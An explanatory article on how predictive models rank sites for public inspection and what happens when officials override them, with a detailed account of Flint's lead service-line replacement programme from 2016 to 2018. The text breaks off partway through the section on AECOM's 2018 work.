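# Predictive models for public inspections, and what happens when officials override them

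## How a model ranks sites for inspection, and what counts as an override

Cities, utilities and regulators inspect pipes, buildings, restaurants, power lines and workplaces to check that they are safe. An agency rarely has enough inspectors to visit every site it is responsible for, and defects usually stay hidden until somebody enters the building or digs the hole. Some agencies therefore use predictive models, which are statistical programs fitted to past records, to decide where to look first. Officials sometimes depart from the model's order, and the main question is whether they then find more or fewer defects than they would have by following it.

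Agencies can have far too few inspections to cover every site. For *Firebird*, Madaio, Zhang and colleagues (2016) worked with the fire department of Atlanta, which inspected 2,573 commercial properties a year. They matched the department's list against business licences and other records and found 19,397 more properties of the same kinds. Some of those kinds were broad, so they also drew up a stricter list of 6,096. Of the city's 507 motor repair shops, only 186 were on the department's list. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1 per cent of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. In Flint, Michigan, where corroding pipes put lead into the drinking water from 2014, inspections were limited by cost. The city did not know which of its service lines,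 the pipes that join buildings to the water main, contained lead, and digging up a single line cost $2,500 to $5,000, according to *ActiveRemediation* by Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018).

### From records to work orders

Ranking starts with a list of sites and whatever records describe them. For a house, these may include its age, value and location, some water tests, and an old index card listing the pipe material. Combining the records into one table can be harder than the statistics. Madaio and colleagues joined eight datasets in which the same building could appear under different names, addresses and identification numbers.

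The analyst then marks each inspected site as defective or sound. A program looks for combinations of recorded features that go with defects at those sites, and uses them to estimate the probability that each uninspected site has the defect. This estimate is the site's risk score. The program ranks the uninspected sites from highest score to lowest, and a supervisor turns the top of the ranking, say the first forty addresses, into the week's work orders. Crews report what they find, and the analyst adds the results to the data and refits the model to produce the next week's scores.

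The simplest measure of success is the hit rate, the share of inspections or excavations that find the defect. In Flint, about 81 per cent of replacement visits up to September 2017 found a line that needed replacing. A hit rate means little without the base rate, the share of all uninspected sites that have the defect. If 80 per cent of a city's uninspected lines are lead, choosing sites at random would give a hit rate of 80 per cent on average.

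A model is calibrated if its scores match outcomes, so that about 70 per cent of the sites scored 0.7 turn out to have the defect, and likewise at every other score. A model can rank well without being calibrated. Halving all of a calibrated model's scores would leave the order and the hit rate unchanged, but the scores would no longer match the outcomes. A model that gave every site the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. Calibration matters for estimating how many defects a particular list of addresses ought to contain, and nobody can judge an override without such an estimate.

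Published accuracy figures often measure something other than the hit rate. Madaio and colleagues report that their model caught 71 per cent of fires at a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. At that cut-off, it flagged 71 per cent of the buildings that burned and 20 per cent of those that did not. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 buildings in 1,000 burn. The model would flag about 36 of them and 190 of the other 950, so about 16 per cent of the flagged buildings would burn. That hit rate is about three times the base rate of 5 per cent, but far below the 71 per cent that a reader might mistake for it.

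### An invented city

In this invented example, a city has 1,000 sites, 200 in each of five wards, and money for 100 visits. A well-calibrated model scores 100 sites at 0.7, another 200 at 0.3, and the remaining 700 at 0.1. The expected number of defects is 100 × 0.7 + 200 × 0.3 + 700 × 0.1 = 200, so the base rate is 20 per cent. The high scores cluster in wards A and B.

| Ward | Sites scored 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.1 | Expected defects | Ranking: visits → finds | Equal shares: visits → finds | Random choice: visits → finds (average) |
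|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 / 40 / 100 | 64 | 60 → 42 | 20 → 14 | 20 → 6.4 |
| B | 30 / 50 / 120 | 48 | 30 → 21 | 20 → 14 | 20 → 4.8 |
| C | 10 / 60 / 130 | 38 | 10 → 7 | 20 → 10 | 20 → 3.8 |
| D | 0 / 40 / 160 | 28 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 6 | 20 → 2.8 |
| E | 0 / 10 / 190 | 22 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 4 | 20 → 2.2 |
| City | 100 / 200 / 700 | 200 | 100 → 70 | 100 → 48 | 100 → 20 |

Inspectors find 70 defects if they follow the ranking and 20 if they choose sites at random. If they instead make 20 visits to every ward, choosing the sites with the highest scores in each, they find 48. This equal-shares rule finds 22 fewer defects than the full ranking, rather than 50 fewer, because inspectors still use the ranking within each ward. These counts don't settle whether that loss is acceptable. Under the pure ranking, nobody visits Ward D, which probably has 28 defects.

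### What a model learns from suspicious sites

The arithmetic above assumed that the scores were valid for every site. In practice, a model is trained on sites that somebody chose to inspect, usually because they looked suspicious. The agency doesn't know the outcomes for the sites it didn't inspect, which statisticians call the selective-labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that a model trained on such data estimates how likely a defect is at sites where a human already thought one likely, when the agency needs an estimate for every site.

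Suppose the only old houses inspectors have entered are those whose owners complained of discoloured water, and 60 per cent of them had defects. The training data contain no old house without a complaint, so the model cannot learn that the complaint mattered. It will score every old house near 0.6, although the true figure for those without complaints may be 0.2. Scores can also be too low. If inspectors never went to the newer districts, the model has no recorded defects there to learn from, and its low scores for those districts are largely guesswork.

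Analysts have a few ways to reduce this problem. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combines 9.6 million reports from New York residents with 1.04 million city inspection ratings. It excludes rodent inspections triggered by residents' reports, because its method needs ratings free of reporting bias. Atlanta's model avoids most of the difficulty by predicting fires, which come to light whether or not anyone inspected the building, although fires are not quite what inspectors look for.

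Following a ranking strictly can make the problem worse, because each round of visits adds more data on the kinds of sites the model already ranks highly. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studied the same loop in insurance claims. In its simulations, when an insurer always investigated the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud, its model could fail to learn the true pattern, however many claims it processed. The model did learn the pattern when the insurer instead chose claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability, so that a claim scored 0.6 was six times as likely to be chosen as one scored 0.1. This evidence comes only from simulations, and the general conditions under which the method works remain a conjecture.

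The remedy in both settings is the exploratory inspection, which is chosen to improve the model's data rather than because anyone expects a defect. Flint badly needed such inspections because its first 250 or so verified lines came mostly from houses that officials had picked because lead seemed nearly certain, and these were concentrated in three neighbourhoods. Abernethy and colleagues persuaded the city to use a hydrovac, a truck that exposes a pipe through a small hole with water jets and suction. A hydrovac inspection could cost as little as $250, and the researchers had wide discretion over where the trucks went. They chose some houses to be statistically representative of the city and others that were of particular interest.

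Exploration reduces the number of finds in the short run. If the invented city kept 90 visits for the top of its ranking and drew ten at random from the rest, it would expect 63 finds from the ranked visits and one or two from the others, five or six fewer than if all 100 visits went to the top. If it drew all 100 visits in proportion to score, only 35 would go to the top group, and the expected total would drop to 37. When people are at risk, an agency would presumably choose something close to the first design.

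Hit rate is therefore the wrong measure for exploratory inspections. When Abernethy and colleagues simulated several rules for choosing hydrovac sites, sending the trucks to the houses most likely to have lead gave the trucks their highest hit rate, but a rule that favoured informative houses saved more money. Agencies should use their non-random results too. In tests on US tax audits, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) found that a model trained only on randomly chosen audits selected cases less well than one also trained on ordinary audits, though the paper warns that ordinary audits can make biases worse.

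Analysts can skip exploration and reweight the inspected sites to resemble the whole city if every kind of site had some real chance of a visit. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* disputes that assumption for decisions by human experts. If inspectors all pass over the same kind of building, there are no results from those buildings to reweight.

### Three forms of override

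An override is any decision to inspect sites in a different order from the model's ranking. Overrides take three forms, which differ considerably in how much they still use the model.

In a case-by-case override, an inspector or official departs from the ranking for a single site and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. An allocation rule is a standing constraint on the ranking, such as the equal number of visits per ward in the invented city. It changes many visits at once, but officials still use the scores within it. Discarding the model means assigning all work without the ranking, as Flint did in 2018. A city that does this may still find defects at above the base rate, because officials have their own knowledge of where the defects are, but it loses whatever the scores added to that knowledge.

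The best reason to override a model is private knowledge. An inspector may know, for example, that the owner replaced a pipe last summer and that the paperwork has not arrived. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022), a study of judges' bail decisions, centers on whether people who override an algorithm add information it lacks or add error. Both feel the same to the person doing it. Private knowledge should mostly lead officials to override the model case by case. It is a poor reason to discard the model unless they know something about nearly every site.

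Efforts to treat districts fairly tend to produce allocation rules, which need not make inspections much less efficient. Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, studied New York's parks department, which receives far more requests for tree inspections than it can meet and divides its inspectors among the five boroughs. The department has no risk ratings for trees it has not inspected, so it can rank requests only by category, such as hazard or damaged pavement. Using requests from 2019, Liu and Garg simulated thousands of ways of dividing the work. They measured efficiency by delays, weighted by urgency, and added a penalty for requests that were never inspected. They measured equity by the gap between the best- and worst-served boroughs.

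The most equitable division was 12.8 per cent less efficient than the most efficient one and narrowed the gap between boroughs by 48.3 per cent. Both were more efficient and more equitable than what the city had done. These results are simulated and depend on urgency weights that Liu and Garg set in consultation with the department. Their theoretical model also predicts that equity reduces efficiency more when districts differ sharply and capacity is tight. The invented city meets both conditions, and its equal-shares rule loses almost a third of the finds.

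Convenience is sometimes a good reason to override the ranking. New York's tree inspectors work from offices spread around the boroughs, and in the time it takes to cross the city for one tree, an inspector could check several nearby. A hydrovac cannot dig through a paved driveway, whatever the site's score. The right comparison in such cases is finds per day or per dollar. If crews in the invented city could make 150 visits by working street by street instead of 100 by following the ranking, they would find more as long as their hit rate was above 47 per cent.

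Distrust more often leads officials to discard a model altogether. The Regulatory Review concedes that many prediction algorithms are "black box" systems that raise concerns about transparency and fairness. An official who cannot see why a model ranked an address first can judge the model only by its track record, which a new model does not have.

Pressure from residents and councillors clearly matters, though it is seldom recorded as a reason for an override. In Flint, the city council oversaw full excavations, and Abernethy and colleagues say their model influenced the choice of houses for replacement less than it influenced the hydrovac inspections, because replacement was more difficult politically and logistically. Officials may give each ward an equal share out of principle, as the quickest way to stop complaints from councillors, or for both reasons. The number of finds is the same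 whatever the motive, so the reason given for an override is weak evidence about its effect.

### What a fair test needs

An official's choices should be compared with what the ranking would have found in the same number of visits. Suppose an official in the invented city strikes ten addresses, each scored 0.7, off the top hundred, sends crews to ten of her own choosing, and finds five defects. Her hit rate is 50 per cent against a base rate of 20, but the ten addresses she struck should contain seven defects, so she probably found two fewer than the ranking would have. Angelova and colleagues likewise compare each bail judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a judge who is merely more lenient does not appear less accurate.

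The effect of the official's override is uncertain because nobody visited the ten sites she struck off. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) uses the term "ambiguous set" for cases that the algorithm would have chosen but the human did not, so their outcomes were never observed. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all ten of the sites may have defects, so her override may have led to anything from five more finds to five fewer. Calibration narrows this to a best guess of two fewer. However, that guess assumes her ten were typical of sites scored 0.7, and she may be claiming that they were not, since she knew that several owners had already made repairs.

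Most arguments about overrides depend on whether officials know something the model doesn't, and better statistical methods cannot settle that question. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when the decision-maker sees information the model lacks, the data generally support only a range of answers. To get a single number, the analyst must assume that inspected and uninspected sites with the same records are alike, and that every kind of site had some chance of being inspected and some chance of being passed over. Officials' private knowledge, which the test was supposed to detect, breaks the first assumption.

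An agency can evaluate overrides by inspecting a random sample of the addresses its officials struck off, or by randomly choosing which districts follow the ranking in a given month. Bail researchers similarly use the near-random assignment of defendants to judges. Occasionally an agency ends up inspecting almost every site, as Flint did, which reveals what the skipped sites contained. These comparisons also require that the outcome not depend on how the decision was made, a condition D'Amour states for decisions in general. It can fail if inspectors search a kitchen more thoroughly because they know it has a high score.

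The effect of an override can be measured by how many defects inspectors find or by how soon they find them. If a programme will eventually reach every site, any order of visits finds the same 200 defects in the invented city, and an override can change only when they are found. If each batch of 100 visits takes a month and the scores stay fixed, inspectors find the average defect in month 3.55 under the ranking and in month 5.5 under random choice. That delay matters to a family drinking from a lead pipe, but it is a different harm from leaving the pipe in the ground because the money ran out.

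Inspecting the sites most likely to have defects also does not always prevent the most harm. Flint's officials chose their first houses partly by whether pregnant women or children under six lived there, and about a third of the city's homes stood empty. A house with an infant and a score of 0.5 may deserve a visit before a vacant house with a score of 0.7. An official who chooses houses this way will lower the hit rate but may well prevent more poisoning.

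There is some evidence that ranking workplaces by risk works nearly as well as ranking them by how much an inspection would help. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) measured the effect of inspections using an OSHA programme that had assigned some of them at random. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. They estimated that targeting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many as OSHA's actual choices did. Targeting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have averted nearly as many. Both results are retrospective estimates, and OSHA did not try either method.

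## The Flint lead-pipe model, 2016 to 2017

In April 2014, a state-appointed emergency manager switched Flint from Detroit's water system, which draws on Lake Huron, to the Flint River to cut costs. The river water was more corrosive, and because officials did not treat it to control corrosion, it stripped the protective layer from the inside of the pipes and lead got into the drinking water. Residents complained about the colour and smell, but officials paid serious attention only in September 2015, after a paediatrician reported rising lead levels in the blood of Flint's children. The city returned to Lake Huron water that October, and a federal emergency followed in January 2016. Later remedies included extra phosphate to control corrosion, a campaign to flush loose sediment out of household plumbing and, eventually, new service lines (Mantha, Tang and colleagues, 2020, *Tracking reduction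 of water lead levels in two homes*).

Much of the lead in Flint's water came from service lines. Research cited in *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* found that, at the peak of the crisis, children in homes with lead lines took in 4.5 times as much lead per day as children in homes with copper lines, and children in homes with galvanized steel lines took in 1.8 times as much. Flint therefore set out to replace both lead and galvanized steel lines. In this section, a hazardous line is a service line with lead or galvanized steel in either its public or its private part.

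Mayor Karen Weaver launched the FAST Start pipe replacement programme in early 2016. She appointed Michael McDaniel, a retired National Guard brigadier general, to run it with only a few staff. Michigan provided $27 million and Congress later added nearly $100 million, but nobody knew which homes had hazardous lines.

### Records that were often wrong

Flint has 55,893 parcels of land. Federal rules required the city to keep an inventory of its lead lines, but it had not. Officials eventually found handwritten index cards in the basement of the water department, along with a set of annotated maps. The cards went back to 1910, according to *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that sued the city over its water. The number of cards is uncertain, since NRDC gives 45,000 and Abernethy and colleagues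 give more than 100,000.

Martin Kaufman, a geographer at the University of Michigan-Flint, digitized the maps with his students. In February 2016 he estimated that the city might want to replace 8,000 lead lines (Michigan Public, 2016), well below the 15,000 that people had talked about earlier in the crisis.

The entries were hard to interpret. Many gave two materials, such as "Copper/Lead", without explaining which part of the line each one described. Later digging suggested that the second word usually meant the public part. Abernethy and colleagues compared the records with what inspectors and crews found at almost 6,800 homes:

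| City record | Homes checked | Copper in both parts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,489 | 1,115 | 75% |
| Copper/Lead | 1,076 | 109 | 10% |
| Galvanized or other | 2,094 | 113 | 5% |
| Lead | 84 | 24 | 29% |
| Unknown | 2,034 | 152 | 7% |

A quarter of the lines recorded as copper were not copper throughout, and a missing record was a stronger sign of danger than the word "lead". Crews mostly went to homes where they expected lead, so these percentages would be different across the whole city. They still show why it made sense to keep the records and learn from digging what each entry indicated about the pipe. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, describe many of the records as wrong almost as often as they were right. McDaniel (2017), in *FAST Start Program Update and Summary for 2017*, found them somewhat more reliable, correct 64 per cent of the time,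 with about a quarter of entries still unknown after review.

After a pilot at 36 homes, 33 of which had hazardous lines, FAST Start picked about 200 more for the first large phase of replacements in August 2016, again favouring homes with high lead readings or vulnerable residents. By late September, contractors had excavated 171 of these lines and found lead in the public part of 165, or 96 per cent. According to the city's records, only 40 per cent of those homes had lead in either the public or the private part of the line.

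That result discredited the records for those neighbourhoods, but it could not show how much lead lay under the rest of the city. Partly because Congress was then debating funding for Flint, the researchers still warned quickly that more than 20,000 homes probably had hazardous lines. A later, more careful estimate used 159 hydrovac checks across a broader group of homes. It suggested that about 52 per cent of the city's lines, or 29,100, needed replacing, according to the City of Flint's *Number of Service Lines that Need Replacing in Flint Rises to 29,100* (2016). Even a random sample of 159 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and many of Flint's homes were empty. The estimate was too high, as the researchers and McDaniel had said it might be.

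### How the model chose homes

Jacob Abernethy, a computer scientist, and Eric Schwartz, a professor of marketing, led a group of students at the University of Michigan that began working with FAST Start in the summer of 2016. They had a $150,000 grant from Google and charged the city nothing.

The researchers first tried to predict which taps would produce water with high lead levels. *A Data Science Approach to Understanding Residential Water Contamination in Flint* (Chojnacki, Shi and colleagues, 2017) used more than 25,000 water tests from residents, but home characteristics predicted high readings only weakly. Two samples from the same home often disagreed (the correlation was 0.465), and flushing a toilet beforehand could change the result. A pipe's material is much more stable, and it is also what an excavation crew needs to know.

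The pipe model's inputs included each property's age, value and location, the city's unreliable records, residents' water tests and census data on the neighbourhood. The state also supplied inspection results from more than 3,000 homes, where its officials and volunteers from the plumbers' union had checked the private part of the line from the basement, without digging. Age, value and location were the most informative inputs. Cheaper homes and those built before or during the Second World War were more likely to have lead in the public part of the line.

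The model's first stage uses boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts homes by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the house predates 1945 and whether its record is blank, and gives each resulting group a probability. Because a single tree is crude, boosting builds many small trees, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and combines their results. This suits messy records because a blank record can matter a lot in an old neighbourhood and hardly at all in a newer one. The program produces separate probabilities for the public and private parts of each line.

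Trees can still miss whatever the data do not record, such as a builder who used lead throughout one development. The next stage, a hierarchical Bayesian spatial model, starts from the trees' predictions and adjusts them by area. The number of verified lines in a voting precinct ranged from almost none to hundreds. As an invented example, suppose crews have verified four lines in a precinct, all hazardous, in a city where half of all lines are hazardous. The model's estimate falls between the precinct's rate of 100 per cent and the city's 50 per cent. If the city-wide rate carries as much weight as ten verified lines, the estimate is (4 + 5) / (4 + 10), or 64 per cent. Once crews have found 40 hazardous lines out of 40, it rises to (40 + 5) / (40 + 10), or 90 per cent. An estimate depends more on the precinct's own data, and less on the city's, as crews verify more lines there.

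Abernethy and colleagues used the homes' risk scores to choose which ones would get a hydrovac check. Their method was a variant of importance-weighted active learning, which selects homes at random but gives those with uncertain scores a higher chance. Checking a home scored 0.99 adds almost no information because the result is nearly certain. In the standard version, the analyst then weights each result by the inverse of the home's chance of selection, so a home with twice the chance counts half as much. Otherwise the extra checks on uncertain homes would skew the next round of scores. In the researchers' simulations, their variant favoured homes with scores near 0.7.

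Replacement crews follow a greedy rule, going to the homes with the highest scores, while the cheaper hydrovac trucks explore to gather data for the model. In each round, the analyst fits the model, sends out the trucks, refits the model with their findings, then sends out the replacement crews and adds their findings too. The cycle repeats until the money runs out. The researchers also built a phone and web app for contractors to record the pipes they found, which sent new results to the database immediately.

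Abernethy and colleagues believed they were the first to predict pipe materials house by house across a water system from incomplete data. Goovaerts makes a similar claim in *How Geostatistics can Help You Find Lead and Galvanized Water Service Lines* (2017) for a separate Flint model, which predicts a home's pipe material partly from inspections of nearby homes.

### Why a $250 check saves money

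Contractors received $5,000 for a full replacement and still got $2,500 if they excavated a line and found copper, against about $250 for a hydrovac check. Abernethy and colleagues worked through what this meant for 1,000 homes, 770 of them with hazardous lines:

| | No checks | Check 100 homes first | Check every home first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrovac finds a safe line ($250) | 0 | 23 | 230 |
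| Hydrovac finds a hazardous line and a crew replaces it ($5,250) | 0 | 77 | 770 |
| Crew excavates a safe line unchecked ($2,500) | 230 | 207 | 0 |
| Crew replaces a hazardous line unchecked ($5,000) | 770 | 693 | 0 |
| Total cost | $4,425,000 | $4,392,500 | $4,100,000 |
| Cost per replacement | $5,747 | $5,705 | $5,325 |

Without checks, the city spends $575,000 excavating safe lines. Checking every home costs $250,000 and avoids all of that waste. The net saving is $325,000, or $422 for each of the 770 replacements.

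The same prices can be used to decide which homes to check first. For a home with risk score *p*, a check costs $250 and has a probability of 1 − *p* of saving $2,500. On average, it pays for itself if 2,500 × (1 − *p*) is more than 250, or when *p* is below 0.9. Above that score, the crew should excavate without checking first. This rule depends on the scores being calibrated. If they were all too high, crews would excavate some homes that they should have checked first.

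The figures in the table also hold only if every check succeeds, but the engineers who ran the trucks said pavement stopped 20 to 25 per cent of them. If a quarter of the checks fail and crews dig at those homes anyway, checking every home costs $5,511 per replacement instead of $5,325, and the break-even score drops to about 0.87.

Failures may have been more common than that. McDaniel reported that hydrovacs had worked at 4,656 sites by the end of November 2017, but he listed only 2,581 addresses with a verified pipe material. Of these, 1,130 were copper throughout. He put the savings at $1.6 million, which is close to the cost of 1,130 excavations at $2,500 each minus the cost of 4,656 checks at $250 each. Even with many failed holes, the checks were well worth their cost if crews would otherwise have excavated those 1,130 homes.

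### How accurate the scores were

By the end of September 2017, FAST Start had verified the lines at about 6,500 homes. Abernethy and colleagues trained the model on three-quarters of them and tested it on the remaining 1,606. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen hazardous line higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random scoring would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The model averaged 0.939 over repeated tests, though the paper's introduction gives nearly 0.92.

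The researchers classified the 81 per cent of homes with the highest scores as hazardous and the rest as safe, which was correct for 91.6 per cent of homes. That result is less impressive given that about 77 per cent of the lines in the test were hazardous, so calling every line hazardous would have been correct that often.

Abernethy and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3 per cent and a false-negative rate of 27 per cent, but they must have swapped the labels. A model that flagged 73 per cent of hazardous lines and 3 per cent of safe ones could not flag more than 73 per cent of homes overall, and this one flagged 81 per cent. They also report that it caught 97 per cent of hazardous lines. The model therefore missed about 3 per cent of hazardous lines and wrongly flagged about 27 per cent of safe ones, or roughly 37 missed hazardous lines and 100 false alarms in the test. Missing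 few hazardous lines is the right priority, since a missed line leaves lead in the ground, but the false alarms meant that a hydrovac check was still useful for many flagged homes.

These figures probably overstate how well the model would do in a neighbourhood that crews had not yet reached. The researchers split the homes at random, so a test home could have neighbours in the training data, and neighbouring houses tend to have the same pipes. Webb and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe keeping whole neighbourhoods apart when testing, but the 0.939 comes from random splits. In a more realistic test in the 2018 paper, the researchers refitted the model every two weeks, using only the data available at the time, and tested it on homes that crews visited later. Boosted trees beat the alternatives there too, especially in the early months. All of the tests, however, used only homes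 that somebody had chosen to visit.

### The backtest

To estimate what the full method could have saved, Abernethy and colleagues ran a backtest, a simulation of past decisions under a different rule. They treated the roughly 6,500 verified homes as the whole city. The algorithm chose homes for checks and replacements, and the simulation revealed what each home's pipe was made of only after the algorithm had picked it. The researchers counted only the first 4,500 replacement visits and 2,250 hydrovac checks, because with more visits the simulated city would start to run out of hazardous lines.

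| | What FAST Start did | Algorithm in the backtest |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement visits that found a safe line | 18.8% | 2.0% |
| Hit rate of replacement visits | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| Cost per successful replacement | $5,818 | $5,196 |

The algorithm cut the cost per replacement by $622, from $5,818 to $5,196, or 10.7 per cent. Over the 18,000 replacements then planned, that would save about $11 million, enough for some 2,100 more homes. Needless visits fell by nine-tenths, but each replacement costs $5,000 however well the city chooses homes, so better choices could save at most $818.

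Much of that saving may come from the trucks rather than the model. In the earlier cost table, a city that checks every home first, without a model, pays $5,325 per replacement. That table and the backtest have about the same share of hazardous lines, so their costs are roughly comparable. On these figures, universal checks alone would achieve about four-fifths of the saving. Using the model lowers the cost slightly further and requires far fewer checks, one for every two replacement visits, compared with more than one per visit under universal checking. The model also ranks homes so that crews remove hazardous lines sooner, a benefit that the cost per replacement does not measure.

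The backtest used only homes that had already been dug, most of which FAST Start had chosen because it expected lead. It therefore did not test whether the algorithm could find hazardous lines in the parts of Flint that crews had avoided. The researchers tried to address this with a second simulation of 48,000 homes, assigning pipe materials to the unvisited homes based on what crews had found at similar verified ones. The simulated saving was 11.8 per cent, but the assigned materials came from the same selective data, so this removes only part of the bias.

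Both simulations also left out the time crews need to travel between homes, as the researchers acknowledge, and their cost formula has no separate term for failed hydrovac holes. Real crews worked in batches within a neighbourhood. An algorithm that can send them to any address in the city will get better simulated results than one that has to plan a day's work.

### How much of the hit rate was the model's

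Abernethy and colleagues said they had less influence over replacements, which required several approvals, than over hydrovac checks. The city council had to approve the replacement contracts, and Michigan Public's *Flint's pipe replacement program moving into new phase* (2017) reports that it did so for up to 6,000 lines. Residents needed an active water account and had to sign a consent card, and in rented homes both owner and tenant had to sign, according to the City of Flint's *Mayor and FAST Start Coordinator Announce Plans for Phase 4*. Hydrovac crews mostly dug on city property and often didn't need the resident's permission.

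The choice of homes was also disputed from the start. In *Mayor and Project Manager of FAST Start Address Inaccurate Information*, City of Flint officials defended the selection of the 36 pilot homes against an article implying that most were not high-risk.

McDaniel's team chose homes in its own way, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The team started with Kaufman's maps, the age of homes and the state's rough idea of where the water was worst, then looked for homes with children under five or adults over 70. McDaniel planned to replace 600 lines in each of ten small zones, based on "what was efficient and what was equitable across the city". This allocation rule did little harm to the hit rate because his crews worked in the areas with the most lead.

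This approach could find lead without a model. The researchers joined FAST Start only as it was choosing the roughly 200 homes of its first large phase, when they had full results from 36 homes. Crews still found lead at 96 per cent of the lines they excavated, though such a rate is easier to reach at 171 homes in the worst neighbourhoods than at several thousand. By spring 2017 the city had replaced lines at 785 of the 960 homes it had inspected, or 82 per cent. Fortune (2017) reported that a number of homes with copper pipes had been targeted because of inaccurate records, which suggests that the old records still influenced where crews went.

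Some evidence suggests that the hydrovac checks then helped. Shortly before they began on a large scale, a City of Flint release listed 1,871 lines replaced and 479 found to be copper. A later release, issued after the checks had started, listed 3,505 and 800. Subtracting successive counts gives a hit rate of about 78 per cent between the spring and the first release, and about 84 per cent between the two releases. A move to different neighbourhoods could explain the increase just as well.

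The totals for the whole period also suggest that hydrovac checks raised the hit rate for replacement visits, by removing copper lines from the list before a crew arrived. Route Fifty reports 6,228 replacements from 8,833 homes inspected through 2017, or 70 per cent. Excluding the 1,130 copper lines that hydrovacs found raises the figure to 81 per cent, the same as the researchers' hit rate for replacement visits. The checks could therefore have added as much as ten or eleven percentage points to that rate. Some of any gain was due to the model, which helped to decide where the hydrovac trucks went. But a truck sent to a random address would also have found copper fairly often, and the researchers could choose addresses freely only in the early days.

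McDaniel gave the researchers a good deal of credit, telling Bridge Michigan that their predictions of which neighbourhoods and streets to try improved as his team supplied more data. Route Fifty reports that his team generally followed the model. It is quite possible that the model influenced the choice of areas while officials and contractors chose the individual addresses.

Later accounts tend to drop these qualifications. Webb and colleagues present the hit rates of 2016 and 2017 as results of their model. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) says the city adopted the researchers' plan and that it succeeded. In 2019 the city reached a new agreement with the groups suing it, and the announcement in Informed Infrastructure's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* said the city had successfully used the model to guide replacements in 2017.

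Claims that credit the model with the 81 per cent hit rate are hard to reconcile with the backtest, which treats that rate as the result of officials' existing choices and estimates that the model would have raised it to 98 per cent. If crews had already been following the model's ranking, there would have been little room for improvement.

The hit rate was still good. Random choice would have done much worse even if the early estimate that 52 per cent of the city's lines were hazardous had been right, and the true share was lower. The model, the hydrovac trucks and McDaniel's knowledge of the neighbourhoods all contributed, but the published figures do not show how much each did. In 2018 the hit rate fell to 15 per cent after the city and a new contractor set the model aside. McDaniel and his team had also left by then, so the loss of the model may not explain the whole drop.

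## Flint in 2018: the city and its contractor set the model aside

Flint lost the people who ran its pipe programme before it set the model aside. In 2017, when crews had replaced 3,122 lines, the city council refused to extend the contract of the programme's director, Michael McDaniel, to the end of the construction season. Richard Kuhl, an assistant attorney general for Michigan, warned that the vote would in effect remove a director whose planning had been critical, according to the City of Flint's *State A. G. Says City Council Vote Could Put FAST Start Pipe*.

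McDaniel's contract ended that October. The city chose AECOM, an engineering firm based in Los Angeles, to take over for $5 million, but the contract wasn't signed until 28 December, and the two teams never overlapped. Alan Wong, AECOM's project manager, told The Atlantic that his team should have started in October and could have spent the autumn learning from McDaniel's team.

AECOM presented its plan to residents in February 2018. The company would lay out ten zones, send hydrovac trucks to identify the pipes in each, and then send crews to replace those made of lead or galvanized steel. The target was 6,000 replacements a year. Robert Bincsik, the city's director of public works, said at the same meeting that hydrovacs were cheaper, faster and less likely to damage pipes than ordinary digging.

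This plan could have worked without a model. About 28,400 homes were eventually eligible for the programme, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020), and crews had checked 8,833 by the end of 2017. At $300 a hole, hydrovacs could have identified the pipes at the other 19,600 homes for about $6 million, if every hole succeeded. A ranking would mainly have helped AECOM decide where to start, so that families with hazardous lines waited less.

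### What AECOM knew about the model

In a declaration dated 1 October 2018 (NRDC, *Flint case documents*), Eric Schwartz told the federal court overseeing Flint's settlement that he had emailed Wong five times between January and May and received no reply. Wong said AECOM had only a "heat map", a picture of the city shaded by risk, but Schwartz said his team had offered its database, with a score for every address.

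Other accounts don't settle the matter. Webb and colleagues wrote that AECOM had the expected hit rates for individual precincts. Schwartz said in Bridge Magazine's *How U-M data nerds helped Flint find homes* that the researchers had given the city predictions and recommended addresses. City lawyers later said the programme's consultants had used "preliminary information" from the researchers. These accounts can all be true if AECOM received a map but never accepted the offer of the database.

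The dispute matters less than it might seem, because some of the worst choices of 2018 were between parts of the city, as the results below show. AECOM needed scores for individual addresses to choose between neighbouring homes, but a heat map was enough to show which parts of Flint had the most lead.

AECOM also had to wait for the old records. Captricity, the company digitizing them for free, should have finished in January but took until May.

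### Work in every ward

Weaver asked AECOM to explore in every council ward. Wong said the administration did not want to explain to any councillor "why there was no work in their district". AECOM therefore spread its ten zones across the whole city and at first gave contractors 600 addresses in each.

McDaniel had also planned around ten zones and the number 600, but his zones were small and his crews worked where lead was most common. Most of Flint's lead was in older neighbourhoods near the centre, such as the Fifth Ward, and little was in outer areas such as the Second Ward. Past excavations, the city's records and the history of construction all showed the same pattern as the model, so AECOM could have known where the lead was without trusting the model.

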